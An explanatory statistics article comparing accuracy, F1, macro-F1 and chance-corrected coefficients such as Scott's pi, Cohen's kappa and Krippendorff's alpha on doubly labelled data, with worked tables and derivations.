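# Why accuracy and F1 score higher than chance-corrected agreement on the same labels

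## What do accuracy, F1 and alpha measure on doubly labelled data?

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which separate sources, working independently, give the same labels to the same items. The sources may be people, trained classifiers or AI models acting as judges, and the items may be social media posts, medical scans or newspaper articles. Researchers in content analysis, medicine and language processing measure agreement with formulas that can give very different results for the same labels. Two people who sort 1,000 messages into harmful and not harmful can agree on 92% of them and still score only 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Both numbers can be correct because they measure different things. The F1 score, another common choice, differs from both.

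### Why label the same items twice

Researchers building a labelled dataset usually have no answer key to check the annotators' work against, because the guidelines define a correct label but the annotators are the ones who apply them. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes the standard procedure. Several people label the same sample independently, then the researchers look at where the labels differ, revise the guidelines and repeat the process. Once agreement is high enough, a single annotator can label the rest.

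The second labeller is normally a different person, because someone who labels an item twice may just remember the first answer. Repeat labelling by one person tests whether that person's labels are stable over time, but *Consistency is Key* (2023) notes that language-processing researchers rarely report it. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović had about 15% of their tweets labelled twice, some by the same person and some by two different people.

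Agreement means that two sources gave the same label. Reliability has more than one definition. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) defines it as an assessment's ability to distinguish between the patients in a particular population, and criticises medical papers for using "agreement" and "reliability" interchangeably. Researchers who annotate text more often define reliability as reproducibility, meaning that other annotators with the same guidelines would produce the same data. In practice the definitions lead to much the same test. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) treats reliability as absent when the labels have no statistical relationship to the items, and such labels cannot distinguish one item from another.

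Annotators can agree very often even when their labels are completely unreliable. Artstein gives the example of finding the places where a text renames a gene, which cover about 200 of more than 19,000 tokens (roughly, words). If two annotators each pick 200 tokens and have none in common, they still agree on about 98% of all tokens.

Reliable labels may still be wrong, although unreliable labels cannot all be correct. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, compares a mercury thermometer whose repeated readings vary by 0.1°C with an infrared one whose readings vary by 0.4°C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, and it would still be if its maker had printed the scale two degrees too high. People can also be consistently wrong, and Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two witnesses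 may share a prejudice.

### From two lists of labels to one matrix

A confusion matrix has a row for each label one source can give and a column for each label the other can give. Each cell holds the number of items with that pair of labels, and the agreements lie on the diagonal. In an example that Vanbelle and colleagues work through, obstetricians A and C sort 20 fetal heart-rate traces into normal and abnormal. They agree that 6 traces are abnormal and 11 are normal. A calls the remaining 3 normal, while C calls them abnormal.

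To score a classifier, researchers treat one source of labels as the reference. The reference labels may come from one annotator, a majority vote or adjudication, in which someone settles the disagreements. Precision for a class is the share of the classifier's items in that class that the reference also puts there. Recall is the share of the reference's items in that class that the classifier also puts there. With A as the reference, C has a precision of 6/9 = 0.67 and a recall of 6/6 = 1 on "abnormal". With C as the reference, A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67.

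Class F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class, and it comes to 0.80 whichever obstetrician is the reference. The reason is visible in a form of the formula given by Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*:

F1 = 2 × correct / (bias + prevalence)

Here "correct" is the number of items that both sources put in the class, "bias" is the number that the classifier puts there, and "prevalence" is the number that the reference puts there. Swapping the two sources only changes the order in which bias and prevalence are added, so F1 can also compare two people. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes this use of F1 as common when annotators mark stretches of text, such as names, instead of labelling ready-made items.

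Neither of two annotators is a natural choice of reference, and the coincidence matrix removes the need for one. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, enters every item twice, once with the first annotator's label first and once with the second's. The obstetricians' 20 traces become 40 entries, of which 12 are abnormal–abnormal, 22 are normal–normal, and 3 are in each of the two mixed cells. Entering both orders makes the matrix symmetric, so each class's row total equals its column total. Precision is the diagonal cell divided by one of these totals and recall is the same cell divided by the other, so precision, recall and F1 are equal for each class. For "abnormal", all three are 12/15 = 0.80.

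### The measures

Write N for the number of entries in the coincidence matrix (twice the number of items), N(c) for the total of class c, and N(c,c) for its diagonal cell. The class share, p_c = N(c)/N, is the proportion of all labels, pooled over both sources, that fall in class c. The measures without a correction for chance are then:

- Raw agreement, A_o, is the sum of the diagonal cells divided by N. It goes by the name of accuracy when one source is the reference. Opitz notes that the "micro-F1" in some papers is the same number, as long as every item has exactly one label.
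- Class F1 is N(c,c)/N(c). In medical statistics it is the specific agreement for that class.
- Macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of class F1 over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.
- Selected-class F1 is the mean of class F1 over some of the classes only. Mozetič and colleagues average it over negative and positive tweets and leave out neutral ones.

Macro-F1 can refer to two formulas. The usual one averages the F1 scores of the classes. Some researchers instead average precision and recall over the classes and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019) show in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the results can differ by as much as 0.5. On a coincidence matrix, both formulas give the same result because precision equals recall for every class.

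Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

For labels without an order, the observed disagreement D_o is the share of entries off the diagonal, or 1 − A_o. The expected disagreement D_e is the average disagreement from pooling both annotators' labels and pairing them at random. It equals the sum of N(c) × N(k) over all ordered pairs of different classes c and k, divided by N(N − 1).

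This is nominal alpha. When the labels have an order, interval alpha weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the labels. If negative, neutral and positive are −1, 0 and +1, a disagreement between negative and positive counts four times as much as one between neutral and either of them. In an example from Krippendorff with four observers, 12 items and values from 1 to 5, nominal alpha is 0.743 and interval alpha is 0.849. Interval alpha is higher because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring values. From here on, "alpha" without a qualifier means nominal alpha.

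Nominal alpha also has a close relative in terms of agreement. Let the expected agreement A_e be the sum of the squared class shares. Then alpha is very nearly

(A_o − A_e)/(1 − A_e)

Any score of this form is a chance-corrected coefficient. When A_e is calculated from pooled class shares, the score is Scott's pi, and alpha differs from it only by a correction for small samples. In Krippendorff's smallest example, two observers judge 10 items and agree on 6, which gives an alpha of 0.095 and a Scott's pi of 0.048. With 1,000 items, as in the tables below, the two differ only in the fourth decimal place or beyond.

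The measures were developed separately. Dice proposed the formula for positive agreement, which has since been called the Sørensen coefficient and the F1 score. Scott's pi dates from 1955. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, calculates expected agreement from each source's own class shares instead of the pooled shares used in pi. In 1971 Fleiss extended the calculation to more than two annotators and called the result kappa, although Artstein and Poesio explain that it actually generalises Scott's pi. Krippendorff's alpha, from 1970, is based on the analysis of variance. For numerical labels, it is 1 minus the ratio of the variance within items to the total variance.

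The confusion over names persists. James still presents Fleiss's coefficient as a generalisation of Cohen's, and equates nominal alpha for two annotators with Cohen's kappa. Hayes and Krippendorff correctly state that two-annotator nominal alpha approaches Scott's pi as the sample grows. Scott's pi equals Cohen's kappa only if both annotators use the labels in the same proportions.

### Two tables with the same 80 disagreements

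Suppose annotators A and B each read the same 1,000 messages and mark the harmful ones. Each marks 100, but only 60 messages are in both sets.

| | B: harmful | B: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A: not harmful | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Counting each message in both orders gives the coincidence matrix:

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
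|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not harmful | 80 | 1,720 | 1,800 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

Accuracy is (120 + 1,720)/2,000 = 0.92. Class F1 is 120/200 = 0.60 for "harmful" and 1,720/1,800 = 0.956 for "not harmful". Macro-F1, the mean of the two, is 0.778. Someone who cares only about detecting harm would report the selected-class F1 of 0.60 for "harmful" alone.

For alpha, the observed disagreement is 160/2,000 = 0.08, and the expected disagreement is 2 × 200 × 1,800/(2,000 × 1,999), or about 0.180. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08/0.180, or about 0.556. Calculating alpha from agreement gives the same result. The class shares are 0.1 and 0.9, so the expected agreement A_e is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, and alpha is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.556. The annotators disagree a little less than half as often as they would if their labels were paired at random.

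Now suppose that half the messages are harmful. Both annotators mark the same 460 as harmful, each marks 40 that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 460. They again disagree on 80 messages.

| Measure | Skewed table (60, 40, 40, 860) | Balanced table (460, 40, 40, 460) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Class F1, "harmful" | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Class F1, "not harmful" | 0.956 | 0.92 |
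| Macro-F1 | 0.778 | 0.92 |
| Expected agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Alpha | 0.556 | 0.840 |

Accuracy is identical in the two tables, while macro-F1 rises by 0.14 and alpha by 0.28. On the balanced table, accuracy and both kinds of F1 are equal, and alpha is still lower.

A hypothetical case from Artstein has the same pattern and shows more clearly what reliability adds to agreement. Two annotators classify 100 questions and 100 statements from a dialogue. A question such as "Would you like some tea?" may be a request for information or an offer, and a statement may be an offer or an assertion. The annotators agree on 80 of the questions and 84 of the statements, so raw agreement over all 200 items is 0.82. Alpha is 0.058 for the questions alone and 0.187 for the statements alone, but 0.698 for the two together, which many researchers would call respectable. Nearly all of the 0.698 comes from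 the easy distinction between questions and statements, and the annotators are no better at spotting offers when the items are pooled.

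## Why do accuracy and F1 usually come out above alpha?

Accuracy and F1 usually come out above alpha because they are higher when annotators agree only by chance, and all three scores are 1 when annotators agree on everything. For example, two annotators who each mark one message in ten as harmful at random will agree on about 82% of the messages. Their accuracy is then about 0.82, their F1 for "harmful" about 0.10 and their alpha about 0.

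The algebra is easiest with Scott's pi, which differs from nominal alpha only by a small-sample term.

### How far accuracy exceeds alpha

Subtracting pi from raw agreement gives

A_o − pi = A_o − (A_o − A_e)/(1 − A_e) = A_e(1 − A_o)/(1 − A_e)

The factor 1 − A_o is the share of items on which the sources disagree. The remaining factor, A_e/(1 − A_e), is the odds of agreeing by chance. Neither can be negative, so accuracy is never below pi, and the two are equal only when the sources agree on every item. (If every label falls in one class, A_e is 1 and pi has no value.)

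For the 1,000 messages with few harmful ones, the odds are 0.82/0.18 = 4.56. Multiplying by the disagreement rate of 0.08 gives a gap of 0.364, which is the distance from 0.92 to 0.556. With balanced classes the odds are 1, and the gap equals the disagreement rate. The odds climb steeply as one of two classes takes over, as these values for a fixed agreement of 95% show:

| Share of the larger class | Expected agreement | Odds of chance agreement | Pi |
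|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 2.1 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 4.6 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.905 | 9.5 | 0.47 |
| 97.5% | 0.951 | 19.5 | −0.03 |

In the last row, the annotators never both choose the rare class for the same item. They agree only on the common class, and slightly less often than they would by labelling at random.

*Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables*, which extends results Fleiss published in 1975, shows that pi and Cohen's kappa are also intraclass correlations. Roughly, they estimate what share of the variation in the labels comes from differences between the items. Skewed labels, which nearly all fall in one class, vary little, so the same number of disagreements makes up more of the variation and lowers both coefficients.

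The class shares can therefore matter more than the agreement rate. *Measurement in Health and Disease* discusses a 1990 review in which pairs of observers judged whether caesarean sections were appropriate. The pairs agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. Observers choosing at random would agree on 50% of cases if they called half the sections appropriate, and on 68% if they called 80% appropriate. Raising the chance level from 50% to 68% would lower the coefficient from 0.65 to 0.45 for the pair at 82.5% agreement, and from 0.20 to −0.25 for the pair at 60%.

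Skew can also reverse the order of two results. In *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection*, experts checked health websites against a code of conduct. They agreed on 79.63% of judgements for the criterion "complementarity", with a Fleiss's kappa of −0.113. For "justifiability" they agreed on only 74%, but kappa was 0.463. Solving the gap formula for A_e gives about 0.82 for complementarity and 0.52 for justifiability, so agreement on complementarity was slightly worse than chance. The paper concludes that kappa is the wrong statistic for that criterion. The formula accounts for the whole discrepancy, but whether kappa is the wrong statistic depends on what should count as chance, which the formula doesn't determine.

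Having more classes usually narrows the gap. With K classes, A_e is smallest when each class has the same share, and it is then 1/K. The odds become 1/(K − 1), so the gap is

(1 − A_o)/(K − 1)

At an accuracy of 0.80, the gap is 0.20 for two balanced classes, 0.10 for three, 0.05 for five and 0.004 for fifty. Uneven class shares always make the gap larger. In one round of SemEval, an annual competition in language processing, teams built systems to sort tweets into positive, negative and neutral. Opitz rescored the leading systems, and one of the two joint winners had an accuracy of 0.658 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.473. The gap of 0.185 is only slightly above the minimum of 0.171 for three classes at that accuracy, so the class shares were fairly even.

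Some researchers skip the chance correction because they have many classes. *Classifying Chinese Questions Related to Health Care Posted by Consumers* reported raw agreement as its kappa value, on the grounds that expected agreement is close to 0 with many categories. This is safe only when no class is large. A class with half of the labels adds 0.25 to A_e by itself, so accuracy exceeds pi by at least a third of the disagreement rate, however many classes there are.

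The small-sample term is still missing. Krippendorff's expected disagreement comes from pairing labels out of the pool, and a label cannot be paired with itself. This makes a mismatch slightly more likely than the class shares alone would suggest, by a factor of N/(N − 1), where N is again twice the number of items. Vanbelle and colleagues identify it as Bessel's correction, the same adjustment that statisticians make when they estimate a variance from a sample. Dividing the observed disagreement by this larger number gives

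alpha = pi + (1 − pi)/N

Alpha's small-sample correction accounts for half of alpha in Krippendorff's example with 10 items, but it never lifts nominal alpha above accuracy, even in tiny samples. With the correction, accuracy minus alpha is exactly (1 − A_o)(A_e − 1/N)/(1 − A_e), where A_o is observed agreement, A_e is expected agreement, and N is the number of labels in the pool. This difference cannot be negative because A_e is at least 1/N, the value it takes when all labels in the pool are different.

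### F1 starts at the class share

To compare class F1 with pi, take one class c and merge all the others into "the rest". This leaves a two-class table, whose pi is written pi_c. Class F1 is the share of c's entries that lie on the diagonal, so 1 − F1_c is the share of them that another label contradicts. Each such entry has a mirror image on the other side of the diagonal. The observed disagreement between c and the rest is therefore 2p_c(1 − F1_c), while the expected disagreement is 2p_c(1 − p_c). Dividing one by the other gives

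pi_c = 1 − (1 − F1_c)/(1 − p_c)

which rearranges to

F1_c = p_c + (1 − p_c)pi_c

The same relation follows from the general formula for chance correction in *New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa* (Warrens, 2014). A class's F1 at chance equals its share, p_c, so F1_c exceeds pi_c by p_c(1 − pi_c). This gap is small for rare classes and grows as a class becomes more common.

In the skewed table, "harmful" has a share of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.60, so pi_c is (0.60 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.556. "Not harmful" has a share of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.956, and (0.956 − 0.90)/0.10 is also 0.556. The two values must match because, with only two classes, each class is "the rest" for the other. The gap between the F1 scores comes entirely from the class shares, so it isn't evidence that the annotators recognise harmless messages much more reliably than harmful ones.

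*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), a comparison of agreement measures on two-by-two tables, puts the neutral point of F1 at about 0.5 and rescales the score to 2 × F1 − 1, so that this point becomes 0. Goodman and Kruskal's lambda, as Vanbelle and colleagues describe it, uses the same rescaling. But 0.5 is neutral only for a class that has half of the labels. The F1 for "harmful" is 0.60, far above the chance level of 0.10, yet the rescaled score would be 0.20, which looks like weak agreement.

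The mistake is more serious with a common class. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, describes language-processing systems that had to decide whether "water" was a noun or a verb. It was a noun about 90% of the time, and developers found they could raise the F-score by making the system always answer "noun". Doing so gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.947 for nouns. Since the reference labels are 90% nouns and the system's labels are 100% nouns, the pooled share of nouns is 0.95. The F1 of 0.947 is just below this chance level, and pi is −0.05.

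Different chance levels can also hide real differences between classes. Warrens reprints a study in which clinicians' diagnoses of 223 psychotic patients were compared with those of two research psychiatrists. From the published counts:

| Diagnosis | Class share | Class F1 | pi_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Depression | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
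| Other | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.31 |

"Depression" and "other" are about equally reliable by F1. After correction for chance, "other" is clearly the weakest category, because its share of the labels and its F1 at chance are both more than twice those of "depression". Over all four diagnoses, accuracy is 0.587, macro-F1 is 0.590 and pi is 0.430.

### With two classes, macro-F1 is pi on another scale

Accuracy and macro-F1 are both averages of the class F1 scores, but with different weights. Multiplying each class's F1 by its share cancels the class total:

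p_c × F1_c = N(c)/N × N(c,c)/N(c) = N(c,c)/N

Summing this over the classes gives A_o, so accuracy is the mean of the class F1 scores, weighted by class share. Warrens proves this for any number of classes, and Powers reaches the same conclusion by averaging F1 over the mixture of real and predicted labels.

To get accuracy from the class F1 scores, they have to be weighted by the pooled shares. Many papers report a "weighted F1" that uses only the reference's shares, which does not give accuracy. For obstetricians A and C, whose class F1 scores are 0.80 and 0.88, accuracy is 0.85, while weighted F1 is 0.856 with A as the reference and 0.844 with C.

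Macro-F1 weights the classes equally. With two classes, pi_c is the same for both and the shares add up to 1, so averaging the two F1 scores removes the class shares altogether:

macro-F1 = ½[p_1 + (1 − p_1)pi] + ½[p_2 + (1 − p_2)pi] = (1 + pi)/2

A macro-F1 of 0.80 is a pi of 0.60, and a macro-F1 of 0.50 is a pi of 0, however skewed the classes are. Vanbelle and colleagues credit Rogot and Goldberg with proposing the mean of the two specific agreements as an overall index. The link to pi needs only the algebra above, and the figures that Vanbelle and colleagues publish for their obstetricians provide a check:

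| Obstetricians | F1, "abnormal" | F1, "normal" | Macro-F1 | 2 × macro-F1 − 1 | Published pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| A to E | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| A to D | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

With more than two observers, the identity holds if F1 is calculated from a single table that pools the counts from all pairs, which is how Vanbelle and colleagues obtained these values. Calculating F1 for each pair and then averaging gives a result that corresponds to the average of the pairs' pi values. For A to E, averaging changes the F1 for "abnormal" from 0.66 to 0.69.

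For two classes, macro-F1 contains the same information as pi. The rescaling that fails for a single class's F1 is correct for the mean of the two classes' F1 scores. Macro-F1 and pi differ only in scale, so an increase in macro-F1 from 0.80 to 0.82 corresponds to an increase in pi from 0.60 to 0.64.

It also becomes possible to put every measure from the skewed table on one ladder. Each score equals x + (1 − x) × 0.556, where x is the score at chance:

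| Measure | Score at chance | Score on the skewed table |
|---|---|---|
| Class F1, "not harmful" | 0.90 | 0.956 |
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.50 | 0.778 |
| Class F1, "harmful" | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Pi | 0 | 0.556 |

With two unequal classes and any disagreement at all, the measures always come in this order.

With three or more classes, pi alone no longer determines macro-F1. The chance level of macro-F1 is still 1/K, the average share of the K classes. Opitz shows that on a large dataset, a random classifier's expected macro-F1 is at most 1/K, and that it reaches 1/K only if the classifier uses the labels in the same proportions as the reference. If every class is equally reliable, macro-F1 is 1/K + (1 − 1/K)pi. For the four psychiatric diagnoses, this would give 0.573, close to the actual 0.590. The approximation gets worse as the classes differ more in reliability.

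### The other macro-F1

These results hold when macro-F1 is the mean of the class F1 scores. Another formula averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. With that formula, the relationship with pi does not hold whenever the two sources use the labels in different proportions.

*Macro F1 and Macro F1* gives an extreme example with 10,200 items. The classifier puts 10,100 items in class a and 100 in class b, while the reference puts 100 in class a and 10,100 in class b. They agree on 100 items in each class. Class a has a precision of about 0.01 and a recall of 1, and class b has a precision of 1 and a recall of about 0.01. Both class F1 scores and their mean are 0.0196, and pi is −0.96. Average precision, average recall and the alternative macro-F1 calculated from them are all 0.505. Converting that macro-F1 to pi would give 0.01 instead of −0.96.

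Macro F1 can be calculated as the mean of the class F1 scores or as the F1 of mean precision and mean recall. The second version is always at least as high as the first, and Opitz and Burst found that it gives especially high scores to classifiers that overuse some labels. They generated 1,000 datasets in which about 95% of the items belonged to one class, then labelled the items at random, with each label equally likely. The highest score was about 0.41 with the first version and about 0.56 with the second.

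In ordinary use the difference is smaller but can still decide a ranking. In Opitz's results for the SemEval tweets, two systems tie at 0.660 on the mean of class F1, but the alternative formula gives one 0.678 and the other 0.661. The system with the higher score had very uneven recall, ranging from 0.514 to 0.878 across classes, compared with 0.640 to 0.698 for the other.

Researchers often don't say which formula they used. Opitz found a formula for the evaluation metric in only 23.8% of 42 recent overview papers for SemEval classification tasks. One team wrote that they had trained and validated their model without knowing that the organisers calculated macro-F1 from average precision and recall. Opitz's *From Bias and Prevalence to Macro F1, Kappa, and MCC* reports that the evaluation reports of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning package, use the mean of class F1 by default. Converting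 a published macro-F1 into pi is unsafe without a formula or the code.

### F1 corrected for chance is kappa

Cohen corrected raw agreement for chance, but the same operation works on F1. Suppose that two sources put n_1 and n_2 of n items in a class, and that both put a items there. Now shuffle one source's labels across the items. This keeps n_1 and n_2 fixed, and the expected number of joint items is n_1n_2/n. Since F1 is 2a/(n_1 + n_2), its expected value is

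E = 2n_1n_2/[n(n_1 + n_2)]

Applying the usual correction, the distance above chance divided by the greatest possible distance, gives

(F1 − E)/(1 − E) = 2(na − n_1n_2)/[n(n_1 + n_2) − 2n_1n_2]

The right-hand side is Cohen's kappa for the two-class table.

For the obstetricians' labels, correcting accuracy or either class's F1 for chance gives the same score, 0.6875. A calls 6 of the 20 traces abnormal, and C calls 9 abnormal, including all 6 of A's. The F1 for "abnormal" is therefore 0.80. Shuffling the labels would leave 6 × 9/20 = 2.7 shared abnormal traces on average, for an expected F1 of 0.36, so the corrected F1 is (0.80 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) = 0.6875. Accuracy is 0.85 with an expected value of 0.52, which gives (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.6875. The F1 for "normal" is 0.88 with an expected value of 0.616, which gives (0.88 − 0.616)/(1 − 0.616) = 0.6875.

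Once n_1 and n_2 are fixed, the number of joint items determines every other cell of the table. Accuracy and F1 are then both linear functions of that number, and both reach 1 at the same point. The correction moves the chance level of each line to 0 and leaves the top at 1, so the lines become identical. Warrens (2008), in *On Similarity Coefficients for 2×2 Tables and Correction for Chance*, proved this for a family of coefficients that includes accuracy and F1, under any definition of chance agreement. The definition determines which coefficient results. Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026), in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, derive both kappa and pi from raw agreement in this way.

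A researcher who has two classes and plans to correct for chance therefore does not need to choose between accuracy and F1. The choice does matter with more than two classes. Warrens's 2014 paper shows that overall pi is a mean of the class coefficients, weighted by p_c(1 − p_c). Macro-F1 weights every class equally, so correcting it for chance does not generally produce pi or kappa.

### Why kappa approaches F1 when negatives are plentiful

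In some tasks, nobody knows how many items both sources rejected. Two people who search the web for relevant pages can compare the pages they found, but they cannot count the irrelevant pages that neither returned. Annotators who mark names or phrases in a text have a similar problem, because there is no fixed list of phrases they could have marked. The documentation for GATE, a text-annotation toolkit, states that kappa does not apply to named-entity annotation for this kind of reason.

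Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, showed that kappa approaches F1 as the number of joint negatives grows, so not knowing that number often makes little difference. For studies where it is unknown, they suggested measuring reliability with F1 or the equivalent positive specific agreement.

The identity for class F1 explains the limit for pi. Joint negatives do not appear in the formula for F1, so adding more of them leaves F1 unchanged. They do reduce the positive class's share, and the gap between F1 and pi is p_c(1 − pi_c), which shrinks to 0 along with the share. For kappa, write b and c for the items that only one source marks, and d for the joint negatives. Then

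kappa = 2(ad − bc)/[(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

When d is very large, only the terms that contain it matter. They leave 2a/(2a + b + c), which is F1.

Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, demonstrates the approach with a table that has 227 joint positives, 31 and 50 items that only one source marks, and 192 joint negatives. Evans then raises the number of joint negatives in steps of 200. The following values come from that sequence:

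| Joint negatives | Share of positives | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.535 | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.675 |
| 1,992 | 0.116 | 0.965 | 0.849 | 0.829 |
| 39,992 | 0.007 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 0.848 |

As Evans adds negatives, accuracy rises towards 1 although the annotators get no better at finding positives. Kappa rises too, but it cannot pass 0.849 on this table. In *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, Delgado and Tibau (2019) derive a special case of this limit for a classifier that makes only one type of error.

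F1 for a rare class is close to a chance-corrected score, but only because its chance level is close to 0. F1 for the common class in the same table is near 1. F1 therefore helps with unbalanced classes only when it is reported for the rare class.

### Two ways for alpha to come out higher

With two classes, alpha is never above accuracy, macro-F1 or the F1 of either class, even in very small samples. With three or more classes, alpha can be higher than one of these measures when the two weight disagreements differently.

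Interval alpha can exceed accuracy when most disagreements are between neighbouring labels. Suppose two people rate 100 texts as negative, neutral or positive, scored −1, 0 and +1. They agree on 30 negative, 20 neutral and 30 positive texts. On the other 20, one person chooses neutral and the other chooses negative or positive, with 5 texts in each of the four possible combinations. Accuracy is 0.80 and interval alpha is about 0.86.

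The squared distance is 1 for each of the 20 disagreements, so the average over all 100 texts is 0.20. The pooled shares of the three labels are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. Pairing labels at random gives a negative–positive pair (squared distance 4) with probability 0.245 and a neighbouring pair (squared distance 1) with probability 0.42. The expected disagreement is 4 × 0.245 + 1 × 0.42 = 1.40, so interval alpha is about 1 − 0.20/1.40 = 0.86.

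Two variations on this example keep accuracy at 0.80 and change either the type of disagreement or the class shares:

| Disagreements | Shares (negative, neutral, positive) | Accuracy | Nominal alpha | Interval alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All between neighbours | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| All between negative and positive | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| All between neighbours | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

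Interval alpha takes the order of the labels into account, but even when every disagreement is between neighbours, it exceeds accuracy only if the expected squared distance is above 1. That requires many labels at both ends of the scale. In the last row, alpha is below accuracy because most labels are neutral and the expected squared distance is only 0.40.

The exception arises only when one measure gives partial credit and the other does not. If raw agreement gave the same partial credit, counting each disagreement as its squared distance divided by the maximum of 4, it would be 1 − 0.20/4 = 0.95 in the first row, which is above 0.86.

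Nominal alpha can exceed macro-F1 when annotators are much more reliable on a common class than on the rare ones. Suppose two annotators agree that 80 of 100 texts are neutral and that the other 20 are not, but each labels those 20 negative or positive at random. On average, they agree on 5 negatives and 5 positives and disagree on the remaining 10.

Accuracy is 0.90. F1 is 1 for neutral and 0.50 for each of the other two classes, so macro-F1 is 0.67. Neutral makes up 0.80 of the labels and the other classes 0.10 each, so expected agreement is 0.66 and alpha is (0.90 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or about 0.71. F1 averaged over only the two non-neutral classes is 0.50.

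Alpha is higher here for the same reason it was respectable on Artstein's pooled questions and statements, where an easy distinction made up for a hard one. Pi weights each class by p_c(1 − p_c), which is 0.16 for neutral and 0.09 for each of the others. The neutral class, where agreement is perfect, therefore counts for almost half of pi but only a third of macro-F1. The coefficients for negative against the rest and positive against the rest are each just 0.44. An unweighted mean of the three class coefficients would be 0.63, below the macro-F1 of 0.67.

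## What does each measure assume about chance and class balance?

Chance-corrected coefficients all use the same raw agreement, A_o, and differ only in how they calculate the expected agreement, A_e. Each formula for A_e is based on an assumption about how people would label if they ignored the items. Reporting accuracy is equivalent to setting A_e to 0, which would be right only if people who ignored the items never agreed.

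### Four imaginary guessers

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S (1954) assumes that guessers choose every class equally often. With K classes, two such guessers agree on 1/K of the items. Several later researchers arrived at the same coefficient, so it is also called the G index, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient and PABAK (prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa).

Scott's pi and nominal alpha assume that guessers choose each label as often as it appears in the annotators' pooled labels. According to Artstein and Poesio, Scott meant these shares as an estimate of how often each class occurs in the world. Cohen's kappa instead assumes that each guesser follows one annotator's own class shares. If one annotator marks 30% of items as harmful and the other marks 40%, guessers with those rates would both choose "harmful" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of items.

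Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, objected that pi and kappa treat every item as a possible lucky agreement, although annotators recognise many items and guess only when they are unsure. AC1 therefore models guessing as a fair coin flip that happens only on unclear items. With two classes, a lucky agreement happens when at least one annotator guesses and the labels match, and the chance of a match is then 1/2. The labels don't show how often the annotators guessed, so Gwet estimates it as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of either class. This is the variance of the labels divided by its largest possible value, so it is 1 when the labels split evenly and close to 0 when nearly all fall in one class. Multiplying by 1/2 gives A_e = 2p(1 − p).

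The skewed table of 1,000 messages, on which two annotators each mark 100 as harmful and share 60, gives these results:

| Coefficient | How the guesser labels | Formula for A_e | A_e | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (PABAK) | Every class equally often | 1/K | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Pi, alpha | In the pooled shares | Sum of p_c² | 0.82 | 0.556 |
| Kappa | In each source's own shares | Sum of the products of the two sources' shares | 0.82 | 0.556 |
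| AC1 | Evenly, on unclear items only | Sum of p_c(1 − p_c), divided by K − 1 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

On the balanced table with the same 80 disagreements, A_e is 0.50 for all four coefficients, so each scores 0.84. They differ only when the labels are skewed or the annotators use them in different proportions.

With two classes, S is (A_o − 0.5)/0.5, or 2A_o − 1. This is accuracy rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so it ranks any two tables the same way accuracy does. S can be useful for comparing tasks with different numbers of classes because it corrects for the agreement expected from guessing evenly, which is one half with two classes and one third with three.

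That use depends on counting the classes sensibly. Artstein and Poesio repeat Scott's objection that S goes up when the guidelines include labels that nobody uses. Adding one unused label to the skewed table raises S from 0.84 to 0.88, and adding eight raises it to 0.91. AC1 rises less, from 0.90 to 0.92 with eight unused labels. Pi, alpha and kappa do not change, because an unused label has a share of 0. Gwet's handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* dismisses the objection because padding the list of labels is, it argues, malpractice that no formula can fix. But labels can also go unused when nobody has padded the list, as in Artstein and Poesio's example of a very fine-grained set of tags, most of which never come up in real data.

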